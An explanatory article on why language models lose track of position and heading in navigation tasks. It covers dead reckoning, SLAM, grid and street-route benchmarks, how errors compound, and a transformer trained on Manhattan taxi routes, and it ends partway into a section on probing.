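# How language models lose track of position and direction when they navigate

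## What an agent must track as it moves

Language models learn to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text, and those that also take images or video are called multimodal models. People now use both kinds to follow directions, explore mazes, play video games and steer robots. These are all navigation tasks, so the agent must keep a running record of where it is and which way it faces, and the record must be correct after every move. Answering a question mostly doesn't require this. Models often lose the record. The strongest models of 2026 keep it almost perfectly when the moves are given as written text, but they nearly always lose their way on long walks through a simulated city.

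*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test at the AI company Anthropic in which several models each tried to steer a Unitree Go2, a four-legged walking robot, through one loop of the office hallways using only the robot's camera. Every model failed, whatever software the researchers put around it. Some models passed the opening to the next corridor without turning. Others reported that the robot was well inside a corridor it had not yet entered, and so ordered the next turn in the wrong place. Sometimes the robot turned too far, or not far enough, and walked back the way it had come. A separate controller handled the walking, and the researchers attributed the failures to vision and memory.

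### Pose and the update rule

In robotics, an agent's pose is its position together with the direction it faces. On flat ground, a pose consists of three numbers: x and y for the position, and an angle θ for the direction, or heading.

An egocentric frame describes where things are relative to the agent's body, as ahead, behind, left or right. Camera images use this frame, as do instructions like "take the second door on your left". An allocentric frame uses fixed coordinates, such as the squares of a grid or the streets on a map. When the agent turns around, things on its left move to its right in the egocentric frame, but their allocentric coordinates stay the same. Converting between the two frames requires knowing the agent's heading.

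The rule for keeping a pose up to date is short. Let x run east and y run north, and measure θ counterclockwise from east, so that north is 90°. (A ship's compass counts clockwise from north, which swaps the sine and cosine below.) Then:

- a left turn adds its angle to θ, and a right turn subtracts it;
- a move forward by a distance d adds d·cos θ to x and d·sin θ to y.

Dead reckoning is starting from a known pose and applying this rule to one's own moves, without observing the surroundings. Biologists call it path integration when animals or people do it.

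An agent starts at (0,0) facing north. It goes forward 3 cells, turns right, goes forward 2, turns left and goes forward 1. The table shows the route tracked correctly, then with two separate errors. In the first, the agent records the first turn as a left, and in the second, it counts the first move as 2 cells instead of 3.

| Move | Correct pose | First turn recorded as left | First move counted as 2 |
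|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0) north | (0,0) north | (0,0) north |
| Forward 3 | (0,3) north | (0,3) north | (0,2) north |
| Turn right | (0,3) east | (0,3) west | (0,2) east |
| Forward 2 | (2,3) east | (−2,3) west | (2,2) east |
| Turn left | (2,3) north | (−2,3) south | (2,2) north |
| Forward 1 | (2,4) north | (−2,2) south | (2,3) north |

The miscounted move leaves the agent's estimate one cell off, and it is still one cell off after ten more steps forward. The wrong turn leaves the estimate about four and a half cells off, and the error keeps growing. After the same ten steps, the agent is at (2,14) but has recorded its position as (−2,−8).

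A forward move of distance d adds d·cos θ to x and d·sin θ to y, so the change in position depends on the heading θ but not on the current position. A mistake in x or y therefore stays the same through later moves, while a mistake in θ sends every later forward move in the wrong direction.

If an agent's heading is off by an angle ε and it walks a distance d in a straight line, it ends up d·sin ε to the side of where its record puts it. A 5° error puts it about 1.7 metres to the side after 20 metres, enough to miss a doorway, and 8.7 metres after 100. The error along the direction of travel is much smaller, about 8 centimetres over 20 metres. Berry, in *Introduction to Mobile Robotics*, gives the same sine term for wheeled robots and concludes that over long periods errors in turning far outweigh errors in distance.

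The position error from a single heading error depends on the agent's distance from the place where the heading went wrong. The heading error rotates the rest of the estimated path around that place, so if the agent returns there, its position estimate is correct again. Its heading is still wrong, though, so the position estimate will be wrong again once it leaves. In real walks, most turns add a new heading error, so returning to one of these places usually doesn't remove the position error.

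A wrong heading also spoils any map the agent makes. Suppose the agent in the example, standing at (2,4) and facing north, sees a table three cells to its right, at (5,4). The agent that mistook its first turn sees the table correctly, in the same part of the image, but records it at (−5,2).

### Drift, and how landmarks correct it

Ship navigators have dealt with this problem for centuries. The chapter *Dead Reckoning* in Bowditch's manual for mariners defines the method as advancing a known position along the ship's ordered course and speed. The result is only approximate because it leaves out steering errors, compass errors, and the sideways push of current and wind. The navigator therefore takes a new fix from a lighthouse bearing, a star sight, or a satellite, and restarts the reckoning from there.

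Localisation means working out an agent's pose by comparing its observations with a map or known landmarks. Dead reckoning and localisation compensate for each other's weaknesses. Dead reckoning works in fog and darkness, but it drifts. Localisation does not accumulate drift, but it needs something recognisable in view, and it is much easier when the agent already has a rough idea of which landmark it should be seeing.

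Animals also combine tracking their own movement with using outside cues. A desert ant takes its heading from the sun, so it doesn't have to add up its own turns. The review *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates* reports that bees and ants also seem to attach a stored direction and distance to particular landmarks. Passing a landmark then triggers the next leg of the journey and resets the error from the last one. The mouse experiments in *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction* show error building up. Mice that searched in the dark and then ran home missed by more after longer searches. In the light, the researchers found no significant link between search length and error, probably because the mice could correct themselves by sight.

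The standard test for people is triangle completion. The experimenter guides a participant along two sides of a triangle, and the participant then tries to walk straight back to the start. *Path integration in Alzheimer's disease*, a review of this research, separates errors in distance from errors in the angle of the final turn. The distance error grows with the length of the outward path, though ever more slowly, while the angular error stays about the same. Even a constant angular error makes the participant miss the start by more when the walk home is longer, because of the sine term above.

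Conventional robots do dead reckoning by odometry, usually by counting wheel revolutions. *Mobile Robot Positioning*, a 1997 survey by Borenstein, Everett and colleagues, describes a test of how accurate this is. A robot drives around a square with 4-metre sides, five times clockwise and five times counterclockwise, and the test compares its final position according to odometry with its actual position. Robots straight from the factory had an average systematic error of 330 millimetres over the 16-metre path. The main causes included slightly unequal wheels, which make a robot curve when it should go straight, and a wrong figure for the distance between the wheels, which makes every turn too wide or too tight. Calibration reduced the average error to 24 millimetres, but it could not correct for bumps and slipping wheels.

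According to Borenstein and colleagues, heading influences accumulated error more than x and y do, so sensors that measure heading directly are extremely important. A compass is the obvious choice, but power lines and steel structures distort the earth's magnetic field, making compasses hard to use indoors. The researchers found no single good method for locating a robot, and noted that developers usually combine a method that adds up the robot's motion with one that uses references in the outside world.

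Landmarks only help a robot that has a map showing them. Without a map, the robot has to build one while locating itself on it. Roboticists call this simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) traces it to work by Hugh Durrant-Whyte, John Leonard and others in the late 1980s. *Towards Ubiquitous Mapping and Localization for Dynamic Indoor Environments* (2026) explains that the problem is circular, because the robot needs its pose to add what it sees to the map and needs the map to work out its pose.

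SLAM programs estimate the robot's pose and the map together and revise both as they go. The program first guesses the new pose from the robot's motion, then compares the sensor readings with the map so far and adjusts the pose and the map to fit. Small errors still pile up, and the big correction comes when the robot returns to a place it has already visited. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey, describes this step, loop closure, as recognising the place, calculating how much drift has built up since the last visit, and correcting the entire path and map to agree. In many systems the path is a chain of past poses, each tied to the next by the measured motion between them. A loop closure also ties the newest pose to a very old one, and the program then shifts all the poses in between until the whole chain fits as well as it can. This correction depends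 on recognising the place correctly, and two corridors that look alike can produce a false match.

### A language model as the navigator

When a language model navigates, no part of the basic setup computes its position (x, y) or heading θ. A program called a harness runs the model in a loop. The harness sends the model its instruction, the list of allowed actions and an observation, which may be a line of text or a camera image. The model replies with an action, often after writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The harness carries out the action in the simulator or on the robot, collects the next observation, adds it to the record and calls the model again.

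A model's weights do not normally change during a run, so anything it can use about the journey so far must be in its context window, the text and images it takes in at each call. The context window contains the pose (position and direction) only if the model wrote it down or the harness supplied it. Otherwise the model has to work it out again from past moves and old images. External state is a record of position, map or progress kept outside the model, whether in a text file, in code or in a separate program.

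*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has models steer through simulated houses with two commands and little information about their position. One command returns a single image from a forward-facing camera. The other carries out a short sequence of moves (forward, left, right, stop) and reports how many it executed and how many remain, but returns no image and no sign of a collision. The model gets no pose, depth reading or map, so to find out what a move did, it has to request another image and compare. When the same setup ran on a physical robot, the report still gave the motion the model had requested, which sometimes differed from the motion the robot made. A robot that turned too little then walked in the wrong direction, while the report showed the turn as requested.

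Harnesses differ most in which past information they give the model. Berman and colleagues kept every earlier camera frame in the context. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), in which models directed a simulated human body, provided the current image and a short written history of the model's recent observations, reasoning and actions. Keeping more history is not clearly better. *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (2025) found that long routes fill the prompt with details of single steps, which makes it harder for the model to keep track of its position and plan. It addressed this with a separate, periodic model call used only to work out the current position.

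Navigation tasks also differ in when the model commits to its moves. In open-loop navigation, it commits to all of them in advance. In one of the Anthropic tasks, for example, the model gets an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and has to write the entire sequence of commands before the robot moves, with no camera. In closed-loop navigation, the model chooses each move after seeing the result of the last. It can then notice and fix a bad turn, but only if the new observation shows the mistake and the model reads it correctly. A model that orders six moves at once before looking again is navigating open-loop for those six.

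### Reading the scene, updating the pose, planning the route

To reach a destination, an agent must read the scene in front of it, know where it is, and choose a route. Each of these can fail while the other two work. For example, an agent can read the scene correctly but be wrong about where it is, or get both right and choose a bad route.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) sorts the failures of indoor navigation agents into roughly these categories, and adds one for agents that depart from their own plan. Its example of a memory failure illustrates a lost pose. An agent is told to walk from one bedroom to another and does so, but it loses the record that it came from the first bedroom and leaves the second to look for "another" bedroom. The agent perceives its surroundings correctly, and its plan would make sense if it were still in the first bedroom.

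Siyao and colleagues found the same split on a larger scale. Their models had to find a piece of furniture or another household object and walk the body up to it. The better models nearly always recognised the target once it was in view. But across all nine models, the agent failed to get within 20 centimetres of the target and stop there in 68% of the episodes in which it had found it. In many of these, the agent stopped well short and declared that it had arrived. In others, it reached the target and kept walking. The setup explains some of these failures, because the interface gave the models no sense of touch or of their own limbs.

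Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, tried to test navigation skills separately. They gave three older chat models a maze as text and asked single questions about which neighbouring cells are open, which branch at a junction leads to the goal, or which general direction the goal lies in. On mazes far too large for the models to solve in one go, they still answered 30 to 75% of these questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the models struggle to combine the skills over a long route. That is probably part of the problem, but guessing would score 25% on most of these questions, so some of the separate skills were also weak.

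A cleaner way to find which part of navigation a model fails at is to remove the other parts or give the model the answer to one of them. Following written moves on an empty grid requires no vision or planning, so a wrong final position there comes from an error in updating position or heading. A compass reading in degrees alongside each camera frame gives a robot only its heading. If the robot then does better, as it did with every model configuration Berman and colleagues tried, at least some of its earlier failures came from not knowing which way it was facing.

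## Following written moves on a grid

Snorkel AI's *Introducing SnorkelSpatial* (2025), a post by a company that makes training and test data for AI, presents a simple test of pose tracking. The model reads a description of a square board with three particles on it, a list of actions, and one question about where something ended up or which way it faces. The model sees no pictures and doesn't choose a route. A program computes the correct answer for comparison.

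The board has 20 by 20 tiles. The board and each particle have a heading. An action can move the board or a particle one step forward, backward, left or right relative to its heading, or rotate it counterclockwise by a multiple of 90°. Moving doesn't change the heading, so a particle that faces north and moves left goes one step west and still faces north. When the board moves or rotates, it carries the particles along. A particle that crosses the edge reappears on the opposite side.

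The 330 problems each have 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 actions. Some questions use the allocentric frame and ask for coordinates, a tile number or a compass direction. Others ask for the location or heading of one object relative to another.

### A sample problem worked by hand

The benchmark's web page, Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, gives a smaller example with a 5 by 5 board centred on (2.5, 2.5) and two particles, P1 and P2. The table tracks both particles, assuming the board turns about its centre.

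| Action | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.5, 2.5) south | (4.5, 2.5) east |
| Rotate P2 by 90° | (1.5, 2.5) south | (4.5, 2.5) north |
| Move P1 backward 1 | (1.5, 3.5) south | (4.5, 2.5) north |
| Rotate P2 by 0° | (1.5, 3.5) south | (4.5, 2.5) north |
| Rotate the board by 180° | (3.5, 1.5) north | (0.5, 2.5) south |

The question is which way P1 faces at the end, and the answer is north. Only the board's rotation changes P1's direction, but a model has to work that out. If it wrongly applied every rotation in the list to P1, it would turn P1 from south to east and then to west. If it took "backward" to mean that P1 turns around, it would answer south.

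### Scores from 12% to 99%

The leaderboard lists 33 models. A selection:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 84.85% |
| o3 | 76.67% |
| GPT-5 | 73.94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45.15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.55% |
| Command R | 11.82% |

Nineteen of the 33 models scored between 11.8% and 15.5%, which is probably close to chance. A guess is right a quarter of the time on a heading question, which has four possible answers, but almost never on a question that asks for one of 400 tiles. If the five kinds of question are about equally common and two of them concern headings, guessing would score about 10%.

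Models trained to write out long reasoning did best, but two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, ended up near the bottom, while o3-mini, an older relative of o4-mini, scored 37.88%. The scoring may explain part of this, because a model was marked wrong on a question if it gave no valid answer in ten attempts.

Snorkel AI found that the five best models at launch became less accurate as the number of actions rose. They did best on heading questions and worst on tile questions, which require the extra step of converting coordinates to a tile number. Relative questions were harder than absolute ones because the model has to get the pose of two objects right. GPT-5.4 has since solved all but about three of the 330 problems. The company now labels the benchmark as archived, and the leaderboard has no newer models.

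### How small errors add up

Suppose a model makes each update correctly with probability p, and that one wrong update spoils the final answer. The chance of getting n updates right is then pⁿ. If p is 99%, that chance is about 61% for 50 moves and 13% for 200, and it falls below one half at 69 moves.

| Accuracy per move | 10 moves | 50 moves | 200 moves | 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% | about 0% |
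| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 14% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 82% |

The formula also gives the accuracy per move needed for a target success rate. To get 99% of 200-move problems right, a model needs p to be the 200th root of 0.99, about 0.99995, or one mistake in 20,000 moves. When p is close to 1, a model has an even chance of solving a problem about 0.69/(1 − p) moves long, so halving the error rate doubles that length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly argues that, for long tasks in general, a gain in accuracy per step that looks tiny on a short test can greatly extend the length of task a model can finish.

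The SnorkelSpatial scores illustrate this. If the 330 problems are spread evenly over the five lengths, a model that makes one mistake in 250 moves would score about 76%, close to o3's result. A score of 99% corresponds to roughly one mistake in 7,600 moves. By this estimate, GPT-5.4 makes about one-thirtieth as many mistakes per move as o3, a much bigger difference than it appears from the two scores.

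These estimates assume that every move is equally hard, errors are independent, the model never repairs a mistake, and an incorrect record never produces the right answer by luck. None of these assumptions is quite true. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that accuracy per step changes over a long task and that models sometimes correct themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding of errors a useful null model that experiments have not confirmed as a law. It reports that failures often cluster at one stage of a run, so runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

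Recovery matters most on long routes. Suppose a model loses track of its position or direction on 1% of moves, and notices and corrects an existing error on 10% of moves. Its chance of having both right then levels off at 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), about 91%, however long the route. Without correction, it would fall towards zero. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar mathematical model with an added state for irreversible failures, and concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on the rate of detection and recovery. On a text-only grid, a language model can only recover by rechecking its own working, because it gets no new observations that could expose a mistake.

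### Turns are harder than steps

Sidhu and Hockenmaier's *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) measured accuracy at each route length and compared two ways of wording the same kind of route. In its navigation task, a model gets one to four instructions, each covering 1 to 10 cells, and must give the final coordinates. The agent starts at (0,0) facing the positive y direction, which is north on a typical map.

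In the fixed wording, "right" always means increasing x and "forward" always means increasing y. In the egocentric wording, the agent turns to face each direction before it moves. So "right 2, forward 1" leads to (2,1) in the fixed wording but (3,0) in the egocentric one, because the agent is facing right when it goes forward. The word "turn" never appears in the instructions, so the model has to infer each change of heading.

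Small models did much worse with egocentric wording than with fixed wording. Llama 3.1 8B reached the right cell in 99% of two-dimensional routes with fixed wording and 33% with egocentric wording. On the egocentric routes, GPT-4o scored 71% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%.

The researchers also split the egocentric results by route length, with 25 problems at each length. The table compares two models' results with a version of the compounding formula that assumes a model always follows the first instruction correctly and follows each later one correctly with a fixed probability, 50% for Qwen2.5 72B and 76% for GPT-4o.

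| Instructions | Qwen2.5 72B | Formula, 50% | GPT-4o | Formula, 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 50% | 72% | 76% |
| 3 | 28% | 25% | 68% | 58% |
| 4 | 12% | 13% | 44% | 44% |

The curve fits Qwen well. GPT-4o's 68% is above it, but with 25 problems a ten-point gap could easily be chance. Both models got every first instruction right, so the assumption that all moves are equally hard clearly fails here. At the start, the agent's left and right match the grid's, and they can differ only after the first turn.

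Results on three-dimensional routes are further evidence that turning causes the errors. GPT-4o scored 84% on these routes and 71% on flat ones. Three-dimensional routes include moves up and down, which don't change the heading, so the agent turns less often.

The models' written reasoning often repeats the same errors. Some models lose track of how the axes lie relative to the agent, and write that "we are facing -Y with +Y to our right", although +Y would be behind. Others work out the new heading correctly and then move as if the agent still faced north. GPT-4o, facing negative x, turned right and concluded that it now faced positive x instead of positive y, though it handled the same turn correctly on shorter routes. The models tended to default to the standard orientation of a graph, perhaps because they had seen so many graphs in training.

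Newer models still make left-right errors when a problem depends on a convention. *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, a benchmark from Snap, has 80 questions on three-dimensional space, and GPT-5.5 got 93.8% of them right. Yet all 16 models tested failed a question that asked for an angle, positive if the target was to the left, and another that asked for the direction to an agent's left. Many returned the direction to the right instead. The scoring also required particular operations and a set answer format, so not every failure came from mixing up left and right. A model that has the wrong sign convention will apply it to every turn, so its errors will be far from independent.

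### Writing down the pose after each move

The simplest remedy is to have the model write its position and direction after every move. For the route in the previous section, it would write "start: (0,0) north", then "forward 3: (0,3) north", "turn right: (0,3) east", and so on. Each new line depends only on the line before it and the next instruction.

This matters because of how language models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce. If a model answers at once, it has to combine the effects of 200 moves within those layers. If it writes each pose down, it does one small update at a time and can read the result back. (What such a network stores internally as it follows a route is a separate question, which researchers have examined in a transformer trained on taxi routes.)

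Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested how much the writing helps. State tracking means keeping a correct record of a changing situation through a series of updates, and tracking a pose is one case of it. The study used three small worlds and up to ten updates:

- In LinearWorld, three people stand in a line and swap places, and the model says whether one is to the left or right of another.
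- In HandSwap, three people swap what they hold, and the model says what one of them has at the end.
- In Lights, switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off, and the model gives the final state of one light.

With no updates, nearly every model answered almost perfectly, so they understood the descriptions. After five swaps in HandSwap, Llama 3 70B was right 32% of the time when it answered directly, about the same as guessing among three objects, and 82% of the time when it wrote out a chain of thought. GPT-4o scored 90% or more at every length in all three tasks, with or without an instruction to show its reasoning. It wrote longer answers to longer problems in both conditions, so it was probably writing out the steps even without the instruction. Chain of thought helped weaker models much less. It raised GPT-3.5's score from 62% to 84% after one swap in HandSwap, but by the third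 swap GPT-3.5 scored no more than 39% even with a chain of thought.

The models made several kinds of errors in their written steps. Llama 3 8B put a person at position −2, moved them three places to the left, and wrote 6 instead of −5. Llama 3 70B merged three swaps between the same two people and wrote that they changed nothing, although an odd number of swaps exchanges the two. It also reported where A stood relative to B when the question asked about B relative to A. Mixtral counted each person's swaps but ignored their order. A model that writes one full update per line has fewer chances to merge or reorder moves, though it can still copy a number wrongly.

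The weaker models did better in a variation where people moved a given number of places left or right instead of swapping. They merged each person's moves by adding them up, which works because 5 + 3 − 2 gives the same result in any order. This also works for north, south, east and west on a grid, but it fails for egocentric moves. Going forward and then turning right leads to a different place from turning right and then going forward, so the model has to keep the moves in order.

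Examples with written steps also help models learn the task. Sidhu and Hockenmaier found that one worked example usually improved small models' navigation more than several examples with only the answers. Their first attempts to train Llama 3.1 8B further on the task made it worse, but adding written reasoning to the training data raised its accuracy on two-dimensional egocentric routes from 33% to 82%.

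### Updates that erase errors and updates that keep them

Mixtral, which wrote out its reasoning in both tasks, was right 38% of the time after ten updates in HandSwap and 78% of the time in Lights. Guessing is easier in Lights, which has two possible answers instead of three, but errors also last longer in HandSwap. A switch in Lights sets a lamp to on or off regardless of its previous state, so the next press affecting that lamp corrects any earlier mistake about it. A swap in HandSwap moves whatever is already there, so an earlier mistake remains.

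*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) turns this difference into a scale of difficulty, based on how programs change variables. The easiest kind of update sets a value once and never changes it. Harder kinds replace the value with a new one, as a switch does in Lights, or compute the new value from the old, as in x = x + 5. The hardest kind lets variables exchange values freely. Pose tracking on a board with wrap-around edges uses the same kind of update as x = x + 5, because a turn adds to the old heading and a step adds to the old position.

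The researchers tested sequences of up to about 64,000 updates. In November 2026 they reported that leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the two easier kinds, but that accuracy on the two harder kinds dropped sharply as sequences got longer. On the hardest problems it fell close to zero.

An instruction that states the heading, such as "face north", would act like a switch in Lights and erase any earlier heading error, whereas a right turn carries the error forward. Landmarks might also help correct such errors. Ithivatana and Bennett (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Reasoning Using LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini follow written moves through a warehouse grid and report its final direction relative to an object. It was accurate on short and moderately long lists of moves but less accurate on long ones. It did better when the surroundings were described with coloured walls than with compass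 directions. Compass directions are as fixed as walls, so the gain probably came from the wording rather than from extra information.

### What late-2026 models still get wrong

The strongest models make few errors on short grids. Sidhu and Hockenmaier report that Gemini 3 Pro also solved harder variants with arbitrarily long routes, fractional distances and turns that were not multiples of 90°. It did less well when it had to follow a route and then describe where one structure of blocks stood relative to another, among distracting objects. On that task, it scored 0.62 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answer.

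Much longer sequences still cause failures. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on warehouse and software-release logs with 2,048 operations, asking for the current state. In the warehouse logs, parcels move between 16 slots, and the model has to say which parcel is in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Opus's failures came from reaching the limit on output length. When given the final state in writing, both models got all 40 right, so their failures came from reconstructing the state rather than reading it.

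By the compounding formula, these results correspond to roughly one mistake in 1,400 updates for GPT-5.6 Sol and one in 3,800 for Opus, counting only Opus's completed answers. The true error rates per relevant update are probably higher, because many operations don't touch the slot in question. Even very reliable updating isn't enough to consistently avoid mistakes over 2,000 steps.

The study also found a risk in keeping a written record. When a value changes repeatedly, models often return an old value of the right variable, an error the researchers call stale binding. In simple tests with 64 old values, all of GPT-4o's errors were of this kind, and each time it returned one of the two most recent old values. A model that writes its pose after every move fills its context with old poses and can make the same mistake. GPT-5 and Gemini made no errors on the simple version even with 256 old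 values, so newer models have this problem only in harder cases.

Repeating each update can also help. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard procedure that scrambles data into a short code, through a chain of dependent tool calls. The transcript ran to 196 steps, and one wrong digit would ruin the result. The researchers sampled several answers for each basic operation and used the most common one. They present the result as evidence against a fixed pⁿ limit. If a model makes three independent attempts at each move, each 99% accurate, and takes the majority answer, two or more attempts will be wrong in about 3 moves out of 10,000. The chance of getting through 200 moves without an error then rises from 13% to 94%. Voting doesn't help if the model has the convention wrong, because all three attempts will make the same mistake.

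### Reversing a real walking route

In *TurnBack*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested models on real streets instead of grids. They generated 36,000 walking routes in 12 cities, including Toronto, London, Tokyo and Cairo. Each model received the directions for a route, with coordinates and nearby landmarks, and had to write directions back to the start. A program traced the model's directions on a street map, and the return route counted as a success if it ended within 20 metres of the starting point.

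Easy routes averaged 925 metres and 4.6 turns, and hard ones about 2 kilometres and 13 turns. On the easy routes, the eleven models got back between 4.1% and 14.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. On the hard routes, no model reached 1%. The program that traced the routes was imperfect, so some failures may have been good directions drawn badly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

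To give directions for the way back, many models took the shortcut of reversing the order of the instructions and swapping left for right and north for south. This almost works, but directions usually pair each turn with the street that follows it, and on the way back a different street follows the same corner.

Suppose a route goes 300 metres north, turns right for 200 metres, then turns left for 100. The correct way back is to face south and walk 100 metres, turn right for 200, then turn left for 300. Reversing the order of the instructions and flipping each direction gives "turn right for 100, turn left for 200, go south for 300". A walker who starts facing south and follows these instructions ends up 141 metres from where the route began.

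Luo and colleagues also measured the models' confidence. On 200 samples, GPT-4o gave its direction words an average probability of 98% when it was swapping words and 92% when it was reasoning about the route. The other models showed the same pattern, so high confidence may be a sign that a model is only swapping words.

In some failures, the model simply lost track of position and direction. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the rough direction from the start of a route to its end, it was wrong on 32% of easy routes, 56% of medium ones and 85% of hard ones. In one case, the walker went 100 metres west, then turned right and went 300 metres. The end was northwest of the start, but GPT-4o said southwest.

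Attaching a simple street map raised GPT-4o's success rate on 200 easy routes in Toronto from 6.4% to 43.7%. The researchers could not tell whether the map helped the model reason about space or let it read off the streets without tracking its position.

### Letting a program do the tracking

Code removes most of the difficulty. This Python program tracks a pose on a grid:

```python
x, y, h = 0, 0, 0                  # h: 0 north, 1 west, 2 south, 3 east
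step = [(0, 1), (-1, 0), (0, -1), (1, 0)]
for move, n in route:
    if move == "left":
        h = (h + n) % 4            # n quarter turns
    elif move == "right":
        h = (h - n) % 4
    else:                          # forward n cells
        x, y = x + n * step[h][0], y + n * step[h][1]
```

The operation `% 4` keeps only the remainder after division by 4, so four left turns bring the heading back to where it started. The program makes no errors, even after 200,000 steps. For SnorkelSpatial, it needs a few more lines to handle sideways moves, the edges and the rotating board. The model only has to copy the moves correctly and get the rules right. If it takes "right 2" to mean a sidestep when the task means a turn, the program will give the wrong answer.

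Snorkel AI left testing models with code on that benchmark for future work. The nearest evidence comes from *FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on room layouts written as structured text. With a Python interpreter, accuracy rose from 56% to 99% on the distance between two objects and from 55% to 96% on viewing angles, but fell from 25% to 13% on finding the shortest path. The researchers conclude that code handles the arithmetic but does not supply the spatial logic the models lack.

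Jiang and colleagues found a similar gain in their text mazes when a program walked the corridors and asked the model only which way to go at each junction. When the prompts said it was at a junction, GPT-4o's success rose by up to 92 percentage points on medium-sized mazes. In the largest mazes, 30 cells wide, performance collapsed again. The program tracked the position exactly, but the model still had to choose the right branch many times in a row.

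## A transformer trained on New York taxi routes

A model that names the right final cell on a grid may have followed every move, or it may have used a shortcut that works only on familiar kinds of route. We can't always tell which from its answers alone. Researchers have therefore trained transformers on routes through a single city, then examined both the routes the models produce and their internal representations.

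Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Manhattan taxi routes in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They generated the routes from public records of taxi pickups and drop-offs, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each route became a line of text containing the origin, the destination, one compass direction per street segment and an end marker. The transformers used the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 but were trained only on these lines, to predict the next item.

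Three models were each trained on a different set of routes. The first set contained 2.9 million shortest paths. The second contained 31 million paths that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks, which wander before they reach the destination.

The text includes no coordinates, so the taxi's position can be worked out only from the origin and the moves so far. This is dead reckoning on a map that the model also has to learn. It is easier than the egocentric grid routes because every move is a compass direction, so there is no heading to track. It is harder because the result of a move depends on the intersection. On an empty grid, "north" always adds one to y, but in Manhattan the model has to know which intersection "north" leads to, and at many intersections the taxi can't go north at all.

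### Legal turns, incoherent map

Partway through a route, the turn that each of the three models rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time. When the models generated whole routes between new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of the routes were valid, and the shortest-path model found the shortest path 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a correct map. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Similarly, a taxi model could choose legal turns while tracking its position incorrectly, since many intersections allow the same turns.

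Their own tests come from the theory of finite automata, which are systems with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Here, a state is the taxi's current intersection together with its destination. A classic result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, says that two different states can always be told apart by some sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference. The theorem suggests two tests:

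- **Compression.** Two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** Two routes lead to different states. The model should accept the continuations that are legal after only one of them in that case and reject them in the other.

A model accepts a continuation if it gives each move a probability above 1%. In the table below, precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

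| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different places almost perfectly, but about half the time it treated a single place as two, depending on the route the taxi had taken there. In correct dead reckoning, the route a taxi took to a corner doesn't affect where it can go next.

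The researchers also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They generated routes between 6,400 pairs of places and used an algorithm that kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not fit the true map. The reconstructed map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. For comparison, they randomly changed directions in correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors in writing directions could not explain the model's map.

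Finally, they forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with a random legal one that left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
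| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The random-walk model coped far better, probably because its training routes were already full of pointless turns. When the researchers forced the legal move that it rated least likely on 75% of turns, its score fell to 51%. They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games kept a coherent board and one trained on championship games did not. (Road closures in a simulated Hong Kong, described later, set general-purpose models a related problem.)

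### What probing can show

A transformer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer revises. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict a fact, such as the taxi's current intersection, from these activations. They test it on routes outside its training data. If it succeeds, the activations contain the fact in some form.

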